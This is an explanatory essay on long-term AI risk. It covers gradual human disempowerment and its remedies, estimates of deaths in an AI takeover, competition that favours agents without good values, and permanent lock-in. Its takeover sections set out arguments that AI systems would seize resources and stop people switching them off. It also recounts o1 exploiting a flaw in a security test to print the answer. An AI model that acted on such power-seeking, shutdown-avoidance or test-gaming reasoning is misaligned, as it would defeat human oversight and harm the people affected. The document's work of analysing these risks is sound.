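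This is a strong objection to the idea that nobody would notice. It is less convincing about stopping the loss of influence, because people can understand a problem and still be unable to escape it. The hammer maker from the start of the report could ask his AI adviser whether to replace his staff. An honest adviser would tell him that if every firm does so, people will lose much of their economic influence, but that if he alone refuses, he will go out of business and his staff will lose their jobs anyway.

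Advisers might help with that problem too. They could draft an agreement that took effect only once all ten of the country's hammer makers had signed it, then check that each one complied. But competition law might forbid the agreement, and a foreign firm could ignore it and take their customers. A government could face the same choice. Its adviser might warn that a new military system had a 10% chance of acting against orders, and that a rival would deploy a similar one within the year.

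Past environmental problems show that societies can notice a problem without stopping it. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut the chemicals responsible. Only a few companies made these chemicals, and they were developing substitutes. The United Nations climate panel published its first report in 1990, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. Burning fossil fuels was useful to almost everyone, and each country gained by letting others cut emissions first. Handing work to AI looks more like the climate problem, because the benefits are widespread and immediate.

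Pessimists also doubt that everyone would have such an adviser. Rich people could pay for better ones, and a company might not build one that would tell its customers to use less AI or tell its directors to stop developing it. People can also ignore good advice. And advice is useful only while people can act on it, so even an accurate adviser could do little if it arrived after votes and strikes had lost their force.

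Societies would be considerably more likely to notice and stop the loss of influence if AI advisers became good enough while governments and employers still depended on people. Whether that happens depends partly on what companies choose to build first, and governments could influence that choice by paying for advisers that answer only to their users.

### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They also say researchers lack a convincing picture of success, in which very capable AI is present throughout society and people are still meaningfully in charge. They do suggest ways to slow the process or protect people during it.

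Researchers have proposed better measurement to help people notice the loss of influence. Economists usually divide income between labour and capital, and Kulveit and colleagues would count AI's share separately. They would also track how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI, how much money it spends unsupervised, how much popular culture people still create and how complex laws have become. To address the fragmentation in her scenario, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

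The measures could be abused in the same way as the mayor's burglary figures. If a government limited the share of decisions that AI could make, a company could pay someone to click "approve" 2,000 times a day and report that people made every decision.

Drills would be harder to fake. A regulator could order a company or ministry, without notice, to overrule its AI system on an important matter or to work without it for a week, and see what happened. Hospitals already test their backup generators in a similar way. If the organisation couldn't cope, the people nominally in charge would have less control than they thought. Mowshowitz asks what anyone would do after finding a problem. Measurement doesn't settle that, but it could help people act while they still had enough influence to succeed.

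### Reserving roles for people

Limits on what AI may do would keep institutions dependent on people. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI's freedom to act in certain fields, or forbid AI systems from owning property. They could also tax AI revenue and use the money to subsidise human workers in important sectors.

Cost is the main threat to such limits. If a human loan officer costs a bank $500 per application and an AI system costs $5, the bank would save $495 per application by getting round a rule that requires the human. Mowshowitz expects some people to act as fronts for AI systems that the law forbids to own things. He also doubts that overseers would do much good if they knew that the AI made better decisions and that they might lose their jobs for slowing it down. Countries that obeyed the limits could fall behind those that didn't. Kulveit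 and colleagues therefore regard limits mostly as stopgaps.

Cheap and popular limits can last, however. New Jersey has banned self-service petrol stations since 1949, and attendants there still fill drivers' tanks. The law has preserved their jobs but given them no particular influence over the state. Governments that want to protect people's influence would have to keep them in posts that let them refuse something important, such as those of judges, senior military officers and the officials who certify elections. These posts are a small share of the workforce, so keeping people in them might cost a country little. It would be harder to make sure that they still understood what they were approving.

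### Owning the machines

Wide ownership of AI businesses would give households income and a claim to control that don't depend on their work or on the government's generosity. But households would have to reinvest most of their returns to keep their share, as the earlier calculations showed.

They also have to avoid selling. When Russia privatised state companies in the early 1990s, it gave almost every citizen vouchers for shares. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply because they needed the money, or put them into funds that collapsed. A small group of businessmen soon controlled much of the country's industry.

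A government could prevent this by giving people a stake they can't sell. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and nobody can buy another person's right to it. But in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut. A stake that citizens can't sell still leaves them dependent on the state that manages it.

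Owning capital may also fail to keep people in power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that it doesn't when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats held most of the country's wealth when the Industrial Revolution began, but they lost power to entrepreneurs who owned factories. Households with shares in today's AI companies could similarly end up owning the wrong assets. A fund that bought shares in new companies as they appeared would reduce that risk, if those companies were willing to sell.

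### Giving citizens AI delegates

An AI delegate would go further than an adviser by acting for its user. It might negotiate a rent, object to a planning application or take part in thousands of public consultations that no person has time to read. Kulveit and colleagues suggest delegates because they could represent people faithfully and still keep up with the AI systems used by companies and governments. People would then be less likely to lose out because those systems are too fast and complicated for them to follow.

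An AI delegate can bargain only with what its user has. No delegate could win a pay rise for a worker the employer doesn't need, though delegates could combine many people's remaining votes, savings and legal rights to better effect. Delegates could also fail their users if the companies that made them had divided loyalties. The law could impose a duty of loyalty like a lawyer's, but a lawyer's client can usually ask another lawyer to review the work. For a similar check, a delegate's user would need a second delegate from a different developer.

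Delegates could also speed up the loss they are meant to prevent. A woman whose delegate votes, comments and negotiates for her may be well represented for years while she loses track of what it is doing. If its judgement drifted from hers, she would struggle to notice. Requiring her personal approval for the most important choices would help, but it would make her delegate slower than those that don't need approval.

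### Slowing down together

An international agreement to slow AI development would address competition between countries, which otherwise puts any country that holds back at a disadvantage. It would also give resistance more time to work. In the earlier calculation, people who could repair some of the damage between rounds would survive a larger initial loss.

Governments have reached a similar agreement on weapons. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where others could detect a test. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. France and China didn't sign, and both later tested weapons in the atmosphere. Their tests didn't undo the benefits of the treaty, but a country that stayed outside an AI agreement might gain a growing economic lead.

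Whether a slowdown limited the development of AI or its use would also matter. Training the most capable systems takes large data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity, which inspectors could look for. They would find it much harder to check whether managers across the world were handing decisions to existing systems. Mowshowitz argues that anyone who doubts that countries could agree to pause development should doubt even more that they could limit use. People and firms would each have to turn down help that was already available.

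An agreement to limit AI training could hold while people kept losing influence to existing AI. Kasirzadeh recommends combining central oversight of advanced AI development with separate monitoring in each sector, which would address part of this problem. A slowdown would be most useful if governments used the time to decide which powers humans should keep, because firms waiting to automate would also be using it to prepare.

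## Why an AI takeover might leave people alive, and what they would lose

In the scenarios so far, people lose influence while AI systems do roughly what firms and governments ask. In an AI takeover, the systems would seize control instead. Some researchers who take this danger seriously think much of humanity could survive, though many people assume everyone would die.

### Why AI systems might take control

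The philosopher Adam Bales sets out the usual argument in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024). It begins with AI systems that choose their actions to achieve a goal. Money, computing power and control of other machines help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals might all try to get them. They might also stop people from switching them off, because a system can achieve little once it is off. By the time they try this, AI systems might outnumber people, outperform them at many tasks and run much of the economy and the armed forces. Researchers don't yet know how to make sure that such systems' goals respect human welfare.

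In a security test in 2024, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started the program itself and made it print the answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* to argue that training AI to solve hard problems also makes it tenacious. But o1 was pursuing a task that people had set. Bales doubts that AI systems will seek power without limit, partly because he expects people to act to reduce the risk.

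### What it would cost to spare people

Suppose AI systems have taken over and want as much energy as possible, so they surround the Sun with solar collectors. They could leave a gap to let sunlight reach Earth. The Sun shines in every direction, and Earth intercepts only a small disc of that light. Its share is

πr² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

where r is Earth's radius (6,371 km) and d its distance from the Sun (about 150 million km). This is about one part in 2.2 billion. The same share of a $100,000 salary is less than a hundredth of a cent.

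Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that the main downside of sparing people, for the AI systems, would be delay. If they built factories and power plants as fast as they could, they might boil the oceans. To keep people alive, they would have to stop and build shelters first, which Greenblatt thinks would probably take less than a month and very likely less than a year.

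A delay would permanently reduce the resources the AI systems could reach, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of range. A probe leaving today at almost the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away. That distance shrinks by about one light year every year, so a year's delay would lose about one part in 5.5 billion of the reachable volume. Greenblatt likewise estimates the loss at well under a billionth of all the resources the AI systems could ever use.

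In a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023), Paul Christiano estimated that keeping people alive would take between a trillionth and a billionth of an AI's resources. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's income is only about $100 a year. People already spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on respecting gods they don't believe in.

### Whether AI would have a reason to pay

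A low price alone is not a reason to buy something. Yudkowsky compares the sunlight to $77 of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he won't do it without a reason.

Nate Soares, who wrote a book on AI risk with Yudkowsky, argues that an AI system with no concern for people would have reasons to kill them. It could use the energy stored in living things in addition to the Sun's, and people might otherwise build a rival AI. Another participant in the discussion replied that the AI could prevent people from building a rival by assigning several AI guards to each person, which would take a trivial share of its resources. The AI would still need a reason to spend even those resources on guards.

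An AI system that took over might leave people alive because its goals give their survival a little weight. Christiano thinks this could easily happen, because training produces messy goals and an AI system might come to care about the civilisation that created it. Soares is more doubtful. He argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that other traits could have served the same purpose as kindness did for our ancestors, so AI systems might succeed without being kind.

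Even an AI system that slightly preferred people to survive might not give up resources to spare them. In the online discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader imagined a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, if sparing Earth meant giving up one galaxy, an AI system that valued people half as much as a galaxy would let them die, even if it could reach billions of galaxies.

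Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up a tiny fraction of its resources however much it could do with that fraction. He thinks most people would behave like this, since few would kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The disagreement is therefore about what preferences training would produce, and estimates of how much the AI would give up can't settle it.

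An AI system that cared about people might also do something they would hate. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that grants every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. Another might govern people by the values of the 2020s forever, or edit people to suit its tastes, as a conservationist might remove painful parasites from nature.

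Greenblatt thinks that respecting what people actually want is a fairly natural form of concern, and that people often show it themselves. An AI system that cared about people's wishes could ask what they were, which would rule out some of the worst misunderstandings. Asking would help less if the AI cared about human survival but not human wishes.

### Trade and promises

An AI system might also spare people because it gained something in return, though it would probably need little from them once it had taken over. Human labour could still have some value, but the AI might get more from the land and sunlight that people used. Yudkowsky points out that horses' ability to work did not protect them once cars arrived.

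People would have more to offer an AI system before it completed a takeover than afterwards. The system could promise to spare them if they helped it or didn't resist, and it might keep that promise if it expected to make other deals later. But people would struggle to tell an honest promise from a false one. If they accepted both, a dishonest system would gain as much from promising as an honest one.

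Greenblatt puts more weight on trade with others. An AI system that spread through space might meet aliens who valued human survival and would offer something in exchange for it. He also considers acausal trade, in which two parties who can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. For example, people who had kept control in some other world might give resources to AI systems there that wanted them. Those people would do this only if they predicted that AI systems elsewhere would spare people in return.

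This would require the AI to take such reasoning seriously and the distant parties to care enough to offer something in return. Soares has called one version of this reasoning "mumbojumbo". The distant parties might also want something other than living people. One participant in the discussion of Greenblatt's notes suggested that an AI system would prefer to store digital copies of human brains, because it could sell those to more kinds of buyers.

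Greenblatt later estimated about a 35% chance that AI systems would intrinsically care enough to spend one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would give them enough reason to do so, provided that they cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

### How people could die anyway

The effort of sparing people could matter a great deal during a war, even if it looks trivial over billions of years. Suppose two groups of AI systems each double their industry every month. If one stops for a month to build shelters for people, its industry ends up half the size of the other's, and it may be destroyed. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

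AI systems might also kill people to gain power, especially if they were too weak to win safely by other means. Greenblatt notes that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that mass killing could provoke a stronger response. His critics reply that AI systems, unlike coup leaders, might not need people to rule over.

His original estimates, all of which assume that a takeover happens, are as follows.

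| Cause | Estimated deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid industrial growth | About 30% of people on average | 15% |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | About 25% of people on average, if industrial growth doesn't cause extinction | 5% |
| AI systems that want to kill people or change them drastically | An 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |

Together these give about a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, which raises the expected death toll from about 25% to about 50% of everyone alive, or some four billion people. Christiano similarly estimates about a 50% chance that a takeover kills billions.

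Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. He later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill most people from about 25% to 35%. A reader who accepted his general reasoning still put the chance that AI systems would care even a little about people at no more than 10% to 15%. These estimates give good reason to doubt that a takeover would certainly kill everyone, but they are too uncertain to support much confidence that people would survive.

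### When AI power takes power from people

Bales asks more broadly whether powerful AI systems would necessarily disempower people. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich and influential, but her patients also gain. The argument that AI systems will seek power is mainly about their ability to achieve things, and showing that people would lose power as a result requires further argument.

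Bales considers three kinds of loss. Domination means AI systems have illegitimate power to make people do things. Incapacitation means people can no longer get food and shelter, form relationships or otherwise build good lives. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

AI systems might try to control people to use their labour or stop them from interfering. But a weak system couldn't do this, and an extremely powerful one would gain little from human workers and have little reason to fear resistance. Control would therefore make most sense for systems in a middle range of power, which Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", and this range may not exist.

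Even within that zone, trade might work better than force. People would fight back against an attack and might find allies among other AI systems, so a cautious AI system could prefer to hire people instead. It could still gain power over them through economic pressure and manipulation, but showing that they would lose most of their own power would take a more complicated argument.

AI systems could also disempower people without giving them any orders, by taking resources for their own use. How likely this is depends on the scope of the systems' goals. A system that has to advise on one share purchase in the next minute needs few resources, while one that tries to make as much money as possible, forever, can always use more. If the second system could take almost everything, it might leave people without enough land or energy to live on, even if they posed no threat to it.

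Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment depend on strong assumptions about AI's abilities and goals, and he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. Yudkowsky would reply that companies have a reason to keep building more ambitious systems. For example, if an AI system escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another.

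In the takeover that Greenblatt considers, AI systems end up with effectively all power, so humanity would be disenfranchised by definition. Bales's distinctions help show what people might still keep.

### What survivors would have and lack

In one outcome Bales describes, people keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy. People could raise families, hold elections and change their laws, but they would have no say in what happened beyond Earth. The AI systems might let people live this way because they cared slightly about human freedom, or because people had weapons that made attacking Earth too risky.

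Without such weapons, their freedom on Earth would depend on the AI systems' continued restraint. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that someone who could interfere in your life at will dominates you even if they never do. On this view, people would not be fully free even if the AI systems left them alone.

Survivors could also be much worse off. Greenblatt points out that AI systems that care only slightly about people might keep them in shelters while destroying the oceans and the natural world outside. They might instead scan people's brains and run them as computer simulations, known as uploads, which he thinks could take only about a trillionth of the AI systems' resources.

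The estimates depend partly on whether being uploaded counts as survival. Greenblatt doesn't count uploading as death if the person consents or would accept it after reflection. Someone who believes a copy is a different person would count more deaths than he does. An AI system could also let everyone live out a normal life but prevent them from having children. Humanity would then end within about a century without the AI killing anyone. Greenblatt would call that extinction, because his definition covers the death of every human within 300 years if the takeover causes it.

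### How bad survival under AI control would be

People disagree about how bad these outcomes are partly because they value different things. Out of 100 points, one person might give 60 to the lives of people alive now, 30 to their freedom and 10 to the use of resources beyond Earth. Another might give 99 to the use of those resources and half a point each to lives and freedom. The table counts resources beyond Earth as lost if AI systems control them.

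| Outcome | Score if lives matter most | Score if distant resources matter most |
|---|---|---|
| People keep control of everything | 100 | 100 |
| People govern Earth and AI systems take the rest | 90 | 1 |
| Everyone lives in comfort, but without freedom | 60 | 0.5 |
| Half of all people die and the rest live in comfort, but without freedom | 30 | 0.25 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |

Two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about how bad it would be for humans to govern only Earth. The one who puts lives first thinks this is almost as good as keeping control of everything, while the other thinks it is almost as bad as extinction.

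Soares and Yudkowsky are closer to the second view. The Milky Way contains at least 100 billion stars, and they think people could use such resources to fill the universe with love and laughter. So they would consider it a cosmic tragedy if humanity were left with a billionth of the universe, however happy people were. A commenter on Soares's post objected that most people care far more about whether AI will kill them and their families. Soares replied that people might change their minds if they thought about it more.

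His view is easiest to accept for someone who thinks that creating more good lives is always better and that people would use the resources well. Someone could reject either assumption and still think it terrible for people to lose their freedom to AI systems.

With Greenblatt's figures, a takeover scores very badly on both scales, so he and Christiano think the exact death toll should make little difference to how hard people try to prevent one. The toll would matter more in judging a measure that saved lives without preventing the takeover, such as better protection against engineered pandemics. In the table, saving the half of humanity that would otherwise die is worth 30 points on the first scale but a quarter of a point on the second.

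## Whether competition favours agents without good values

In a takeover, AI systems act against the people who run them. Even if researchers prevented this and every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, the owners would still want different things. Some would spend part of their wealth on music, leisure, wild forests or people who could never repay them. Others would put everything into gaining more wealth and power. If the second group's wealth and power grew faster for long enough, that group would end up with nearly everything, and very little of what the first group valued would survive.

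People can take this worry seriously without agreeing on which values are good. The worry assumes only that the things people value take resources, and that some competitors refuse to spend resources on them.

### From space colonists to companies

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modelled an extreme version of such a contest. Probes reach a star, build an outpost and launch more probes. The first to arrive keeps the star, because nobody can enforce a claim to it against ships travelling at close to the speed of light. Colonists differ in what they want, and each outpost makes its own decisions.

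Imagine an outpost that waits until it can launch 1,000 probes, of which one in a hundred survives the journey. It leaves ten new outposts. Colonists who launched sooner, with fewer probes, would leave fewer outposts but pull ahead of everyone else. Others could then overtake them by launching sooner still. This continues until each outpost leaves only one surviving successor on average, since anyone who went faster would die out. The colonists at the frontier are therefore those who

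maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

where x is the distance between one outpost and the next, T is the time between generations and G is the average number of surviving successors. Colonists who spend resources on anything else fall behind. Their neighbours who fall behind by accident still have their ancestors' priorities, so they chase the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and moves on.

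Hanson used the model partly to explain why astronomers see so much unused starlight and no aliens. The model assumes that colonists don't coordinate. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), he writes that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to minds in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Humour, dancing and art may have survived partly because they helped our ancestors show their intelligence and health to mates and allies. Future minds might prove their abilities more easily, for example with a test result, and those that gave up dancing would have more time to work. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, digital minds work constantly and have no fun. In another, they replace parts of themselves with more efficient modules until none of them is conscious, though their economy could go on growing.

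The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection could begin much sooner, among the AI systems companies are developing now. Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in success. AI development already has all three, because companies release different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever sells. Hendrycks expects competition between firms and between armies to favour AI systems that deceive people and seek power. He therefore also worries that competition will undermine alignment, whereas the problem described here would remain even if alignment held.

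People often call such situations "Moloch", a name that comes from Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch was an ancient god to whom people were said to sacrifice children. In Alexander's "multipolar traps", people competing for one thing can get ahead by sacrificing something else. Suppose ten cafés in a town all close on Sundays. One opens and takes customers from the others, so they open too. Each café ends up selling about as much as before, but nobody has Sunday off.

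### Whether people's values need people's labour

Even if people can no longer compete with AI as workers, AI systems that serve human values might still be able to compete. When a widow pays builders to put up a children's hospital, her values determine what they build and who benefits. Robots could replace the builders without changing either. Similarly, AI systems could invest, negotiate and even fight on people's behalf, then give them the proceeds to spend as they liked.

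This arrangement depends on alignment, and alignment might put good values at a disadvantage. Profit is easier to measure than human flourishing, so an AI system that pursues flourishing could take longer to build. Research could shorten that delay. But some disadvantages come from the values themselves. For example, a state that refuses to bomb cities gives up a military option, however well its AI systems follow orders.

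### Races that everyone would like to stop

Competition leaves all the café owners worse off. They could end it by agreeing to close on Sundays, or by asking the town council to require it. Each would prefer that, so the only obstacle is a lack of trust. An arms race has the same structure when both countries would rather spend the money on something else.

AI might make such agreements easier, as it might for the hammer makers, and AI systems could perhaps inspect each other's code to check that a promise was sincere. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* adds that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that niceness can win if they are only 95% selfish. This is a fair point about cafés, whose owners may keep an agreement they could profit from breaking if they care a little about each other's Sundays.

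An agreement to close on Sundays is much harder to reach if one owner wants only a bigger chain of cafés. She doesn't value having Sundays off, so closing would cost her sales and give her nothing in return.

### When copying a rival doesn't work

Optimists about whether agents with good values can compete often rely on what Paul Christiano in 2019 called the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that these agents can copy any strategy their rivals use, and so have no inherent disadvantage. The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses an extra mark never hurts, so if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy.

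The standard illustration is a contest between an AI system whose goal is to fill the universe with happy people and one whose goal is to fill it with paperclips. Both first need energy, factories and defences. They can behave identically for a billion years and differ only in what they finally make, so neither has an advantage. They can also bargain, because racing each other would waste resources and leave both worse off.

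This doesn't hold for "locusts", hypothetical agents that want to expand and use up resources as fast as possible and have no further purpose for what they take. Suppose two civilisations are competing for 100 galaxies. If they race, each claims 50 but burns 30 for speed, leaving 20. If they agree to go slowly, each burns five and keeps 45. Two civilisations that want to use the galaxies would both gain from the agreement. A locust counts a burned galaxy as a success, so it gets 50 either way. It will race because it might then claim a few more than half, and its rival must either burn galaxies at the same rate or lose ground.

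Bargaining might get a locust to accept a border if it would lose more territory by crossing than it could win. But no offer would persuade it to leave unclaimed space alone, and any resources offered to it would only help it expand.

Less exotic differences could also give bad values an advantage:

- A government that keeps its treaties may lose to one that breaks them whenever it pays.
- People need air, food and mild temperatures, so a rival made up only of machines could threaten them in ways they couldn't threaten it.
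- The most productive workers might turn out to be digital minds that suffer, and a decent society would refuse to create them.
- An agent that stops to ask whether its plan is right may find that a less thoughtful one has already acted.

Agents that care what their successors value face a further disadvantage. Suppose each new generation of AI systems is 20% more productive than the last. A careful company spends 12 months on each generation because it checks the new system's values, while a careless one spends ten. After 20 years the careless company is four generations ahead and about twice as productive. Its founders' values might not win either, since they could be lost from one generation to the next. The most likely winners would be agents that are happy for any successor to have power, whatever it values.

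These examples don't show that good values generally lose. The strategy-stealing assumption fails if even one kind of rival has an advantage, and many bad values bring disadvantages too. A tyrant who spends heavily on palaces and informers also grows more slowly, and a reputation for honesty attracts allies. Liberal democracies have done well against dictatorships over the past century, but a century is a short test, and both sides needed human workers and soldiers throughout.

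### What a small handicap does over time

Suppose two groups start out equal and both could grow by 10% a year. One reinvests everything. The other spends a tenth of its growth on what it values, so it grows by 9%. The spender's share of the total after t years is

1 / (1 + (1.10/1.09)^t)

which is about 29% after 100 years and 1% after 500. The spender isn't getting poorer. After a century it has more than 5,000 times its original wealth, so this is relative disempowerment, but its rival could now outbid or outfight it.

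But growth at this rate couldn't last for 500 years. If the two groups began by sharing the sunlight that reaches Earth, they would need the Sun's entire output after about 230 years, when the spender would still have about 11%. From then on, they could grow only as fast as their ships reached other stars. Once expansion ends, their shares stop changing, provided that each group can hold what it has.

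The spender could also put off its spending until then. The table compares the two policies.

| Expansion ends after | Share if it spends a tenth of its growth throughout | Share if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 39% | 50% |
| 100 years | 29% | 50% |
| 200 years | 14% | 50% |
| 500 years | 1% | 50% |

Waiting to use its resources protects the group's share of them, but everyone who lives before expansion ends misses the benefits. Waiting also works only if the group still wants the same things when it starts to use those resources, and a society that has done nothing but compete for 200 years may have lost its original values.

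A smaller sacrifice would achieve almost as much. If the group spent a thousandth of its growth instead of a tenth, it would still have 49% after 500 years. By the hundredth year, that thousandth would be worth more than everything the group owned at the start. The early decades would be hardest, because the group would have very little to spend while its members still had ordinary human needs.

Keeping a share also depends on how easy it is to defend. If attackers need ten times the defender's forces, a group with 29% of all resources must put about a quarter of them into defence to hold off a rival that attacks with all the rest. A group with 1% can't hold out even if it puts everything into defence. Distances between stars probably favour defenders, since an attacker has to carry its forces across them while the defender can prepare. But huge solar collectors might be easy targets. If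 physics allows a weapon with which a small group could destroy everything, a large share offers no safety.

### Why good values might cost little in space

Hanson's colonists have no spare resources, so even a small handicap seems fatal. Optimists reply that good values need hardly burden a probe, which would already carry an enormous store of maps, designs and software. An instruction to build a happy civilisation once the race is over might add a billionth to that store and slow the probe by perhaps a trillionth. After a journey of ten billion light years, the probe would arrive about four days later than a rival without the instruction, a delay that would matter less than chance collisions with dust.

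The expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out of reach, so colonists cannot race outwards forever. If they could, even that delay would eventually decide the contest. Computers can also compare spare copies of their instructions and correct errors, which makes them much less prone to mutation than living things.

Selection also needs many generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists travel in short hops, whereas long-range settlement would involve few generations and use limited resources. Crossing the Milky Way, about 100,000 light years wide, in hops of ten light years would take 10,000 generations. If each generation gave the faster kind of colonist a 0.1% advantage, they would eventually outnumber the slower kind by about 22,000 to one. Over ten long journeys, the same advantage would amount to about 1%.

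This is a good answer to the claim that locusts must win everything. It is less reassuring if burning whole stars gives extra speed. A patient civilisation would also burn stars as long as each one burned gained it more than one star elsewhere, but it would stop sooner than a locust. The answer also assumes that people agree on their values and build probes that reliably keep them before anyone else launches, so it offers little reassurance to people who might lose the contest on Earth.

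### Whether competition could create good values

A more ambitious reply is that competition produced human values. Natural selection was often harsh, yet it produced creatures who love their children and enjoy jokes. Competition also doesn't always produce a single ruthless winner. Many species of plankton share the open ocean, even though it looks much the same for thousands of miles. When one species becomes common, the viruses that attack it spread, which gives rarer species an advantage. AI systems might likewise band together against any that grew too strong.

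Competition also rewards cooperation. Suppose two traders expect to meet ten times. Each gains 3 from an honest deal. A cheat gains 5 once, but only 1 from each later meeting, because the other trader no longer trusts him. Over the ten meetings, an honest trader gains 30 and a cheat gains 14. Affection, loyalty and anger at cheats help people keep such relationships going, and other mammals that live in groups seem to have similar feelings. AI systems might be better at cooperation than people, since they could examine each other's workings and would keep a permanent record of any betrayal.

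The arithmetic holds only if the traders can punish each other. A trader so powerful that he could take 5 every time would gain 50 and have no reason to be honest. Cooperation evolves most easily among agents of roughly equal strength who meet repeatedly and remember what happened. AI systems might meet those conditions among themselves, but people would probably be too weak to qualify. Similarly, humans have become very good at cooperating with one another, but this has not stopped them from slaughtering more than 70 billion chickens a year.

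Critics also doubt that this kind of cooperation is what people value, since a colleague who is friendly only while you are useful isn't a friend. Evolution may have given people real fondness for each other because their ancestors couldn't calculate when loyalty would benefit them. A sufficiently capable AI system could calculate this each time and drop an ally once loyalty stopped being useful. It might not need many allies, because it could fill any additional data centre with copies of itself.

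AI systems might also develop recognisable customs without developing anything people would care about. Companies have reputations, alliances and rivalries, but few people would see much point in a universe of only companies. The argument from evolution gives good reason to expect competing AI systems to cooperate, but much weaker reason to expect that their cooperation would include people or that anyone would enjoy it.

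Even a universe of locusts might have some value. Locusts would need science, engineering and a great deal of intelligence to beat their rivals, and if any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, many of them would be conscious. They might also be as varied as the species in a rainforest, though those species also prey on each other. Nobody understands consciousness well enough to say whether such a universe would have any value, which is a reason neither to call it worthless nor to gamble on it.

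### The price of stopping the race

The direct remedy is to stop agents with a dangerous advantage from appearing or growing too strong. Governments could ban the creation of AI systems whose only goal is to expand, or limit how fast anyone settles space, copies themselves or builds weapons. Bostrom concluded in 2004 that only a "singleton", a single decision-making authority with no serious rivals, could control the direction of evolution in the long run. Alexander puts his hope in a "Gardener", a power that would protect human values from competition. He also considers human authoritarianism, but thinks an authoritarian society couldn't compete with unconstrained outsiders.

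A ban on locusts might be much harder to enforce than Sunday closing, which a town council can enforce with one inspector. It might require watching every data centre and every spacecraft, because a single locust that escaped could be enough to defeat the ban. In the earlier example, an agent that began with 1% of all resources and grew by 10% a year while everyone else grew by 9% would have half of everything after about 500 years. That would leave plenty of time to stop it on Earth, where nearly everyone else would have a reason to help, but nobody could recall a probe that had left at close to the speed of light.

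A government with enough power to prevent all this could also misuse that power, and might be impossible to remove. It could call a peaceful minority dangerous and outlaw its way of life. It could forbid inventions that threatened established interests, as medieval guilds sometimes did. Its departments and officials might also keep competing with each other, and gain more power by caring less about anything else.

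How much people would need to control competition depends on which values it favours. If only locusts are a threat, it might be enough to ban their creation and share a defence against any that escaped, leaving everyone else to live and compete as they liked. If honesty, caution and leisure are serious handicaps, a government would have to restrain almost everyone, and people might reasonably prefer to accept the risks of competition.

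## How a flawed future could become permanent, even under human control

A government strong enough to restrain competition could also preserve its own mistakes. No government has yet done so for very long. Hitler promised a thousand-year Reich, but it lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies overthrew it. When a bad regime collapses, people get another chance, so anyone who expects a permanent one must explain what would keep it from collapsing.

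### Why regimes have ended so far

Rulers die, and their successors often want something else. Stalin died in 1953, and by 1956 the new Soviet leader had denounced him. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would hold power for only about four more years if people didn't age. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman cite both findings in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which examines whether AI could make institutions last for millions of years.

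Rivals also bring regimes down, either by invading or by showing that another way of life works better. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and inventions can spread new beliefs, as the printing press spread Protestantism. Rulers make fatal mistakes, such as starting a war they lose.

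Advanced AI could weaken all these causes. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. No successor would have denounced him, and no general would have mutinied. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and a civilisation that had already invented almost everything would face no upheaval from new technology. Better forecasts and advice would also help rulers avoid some mistakes.

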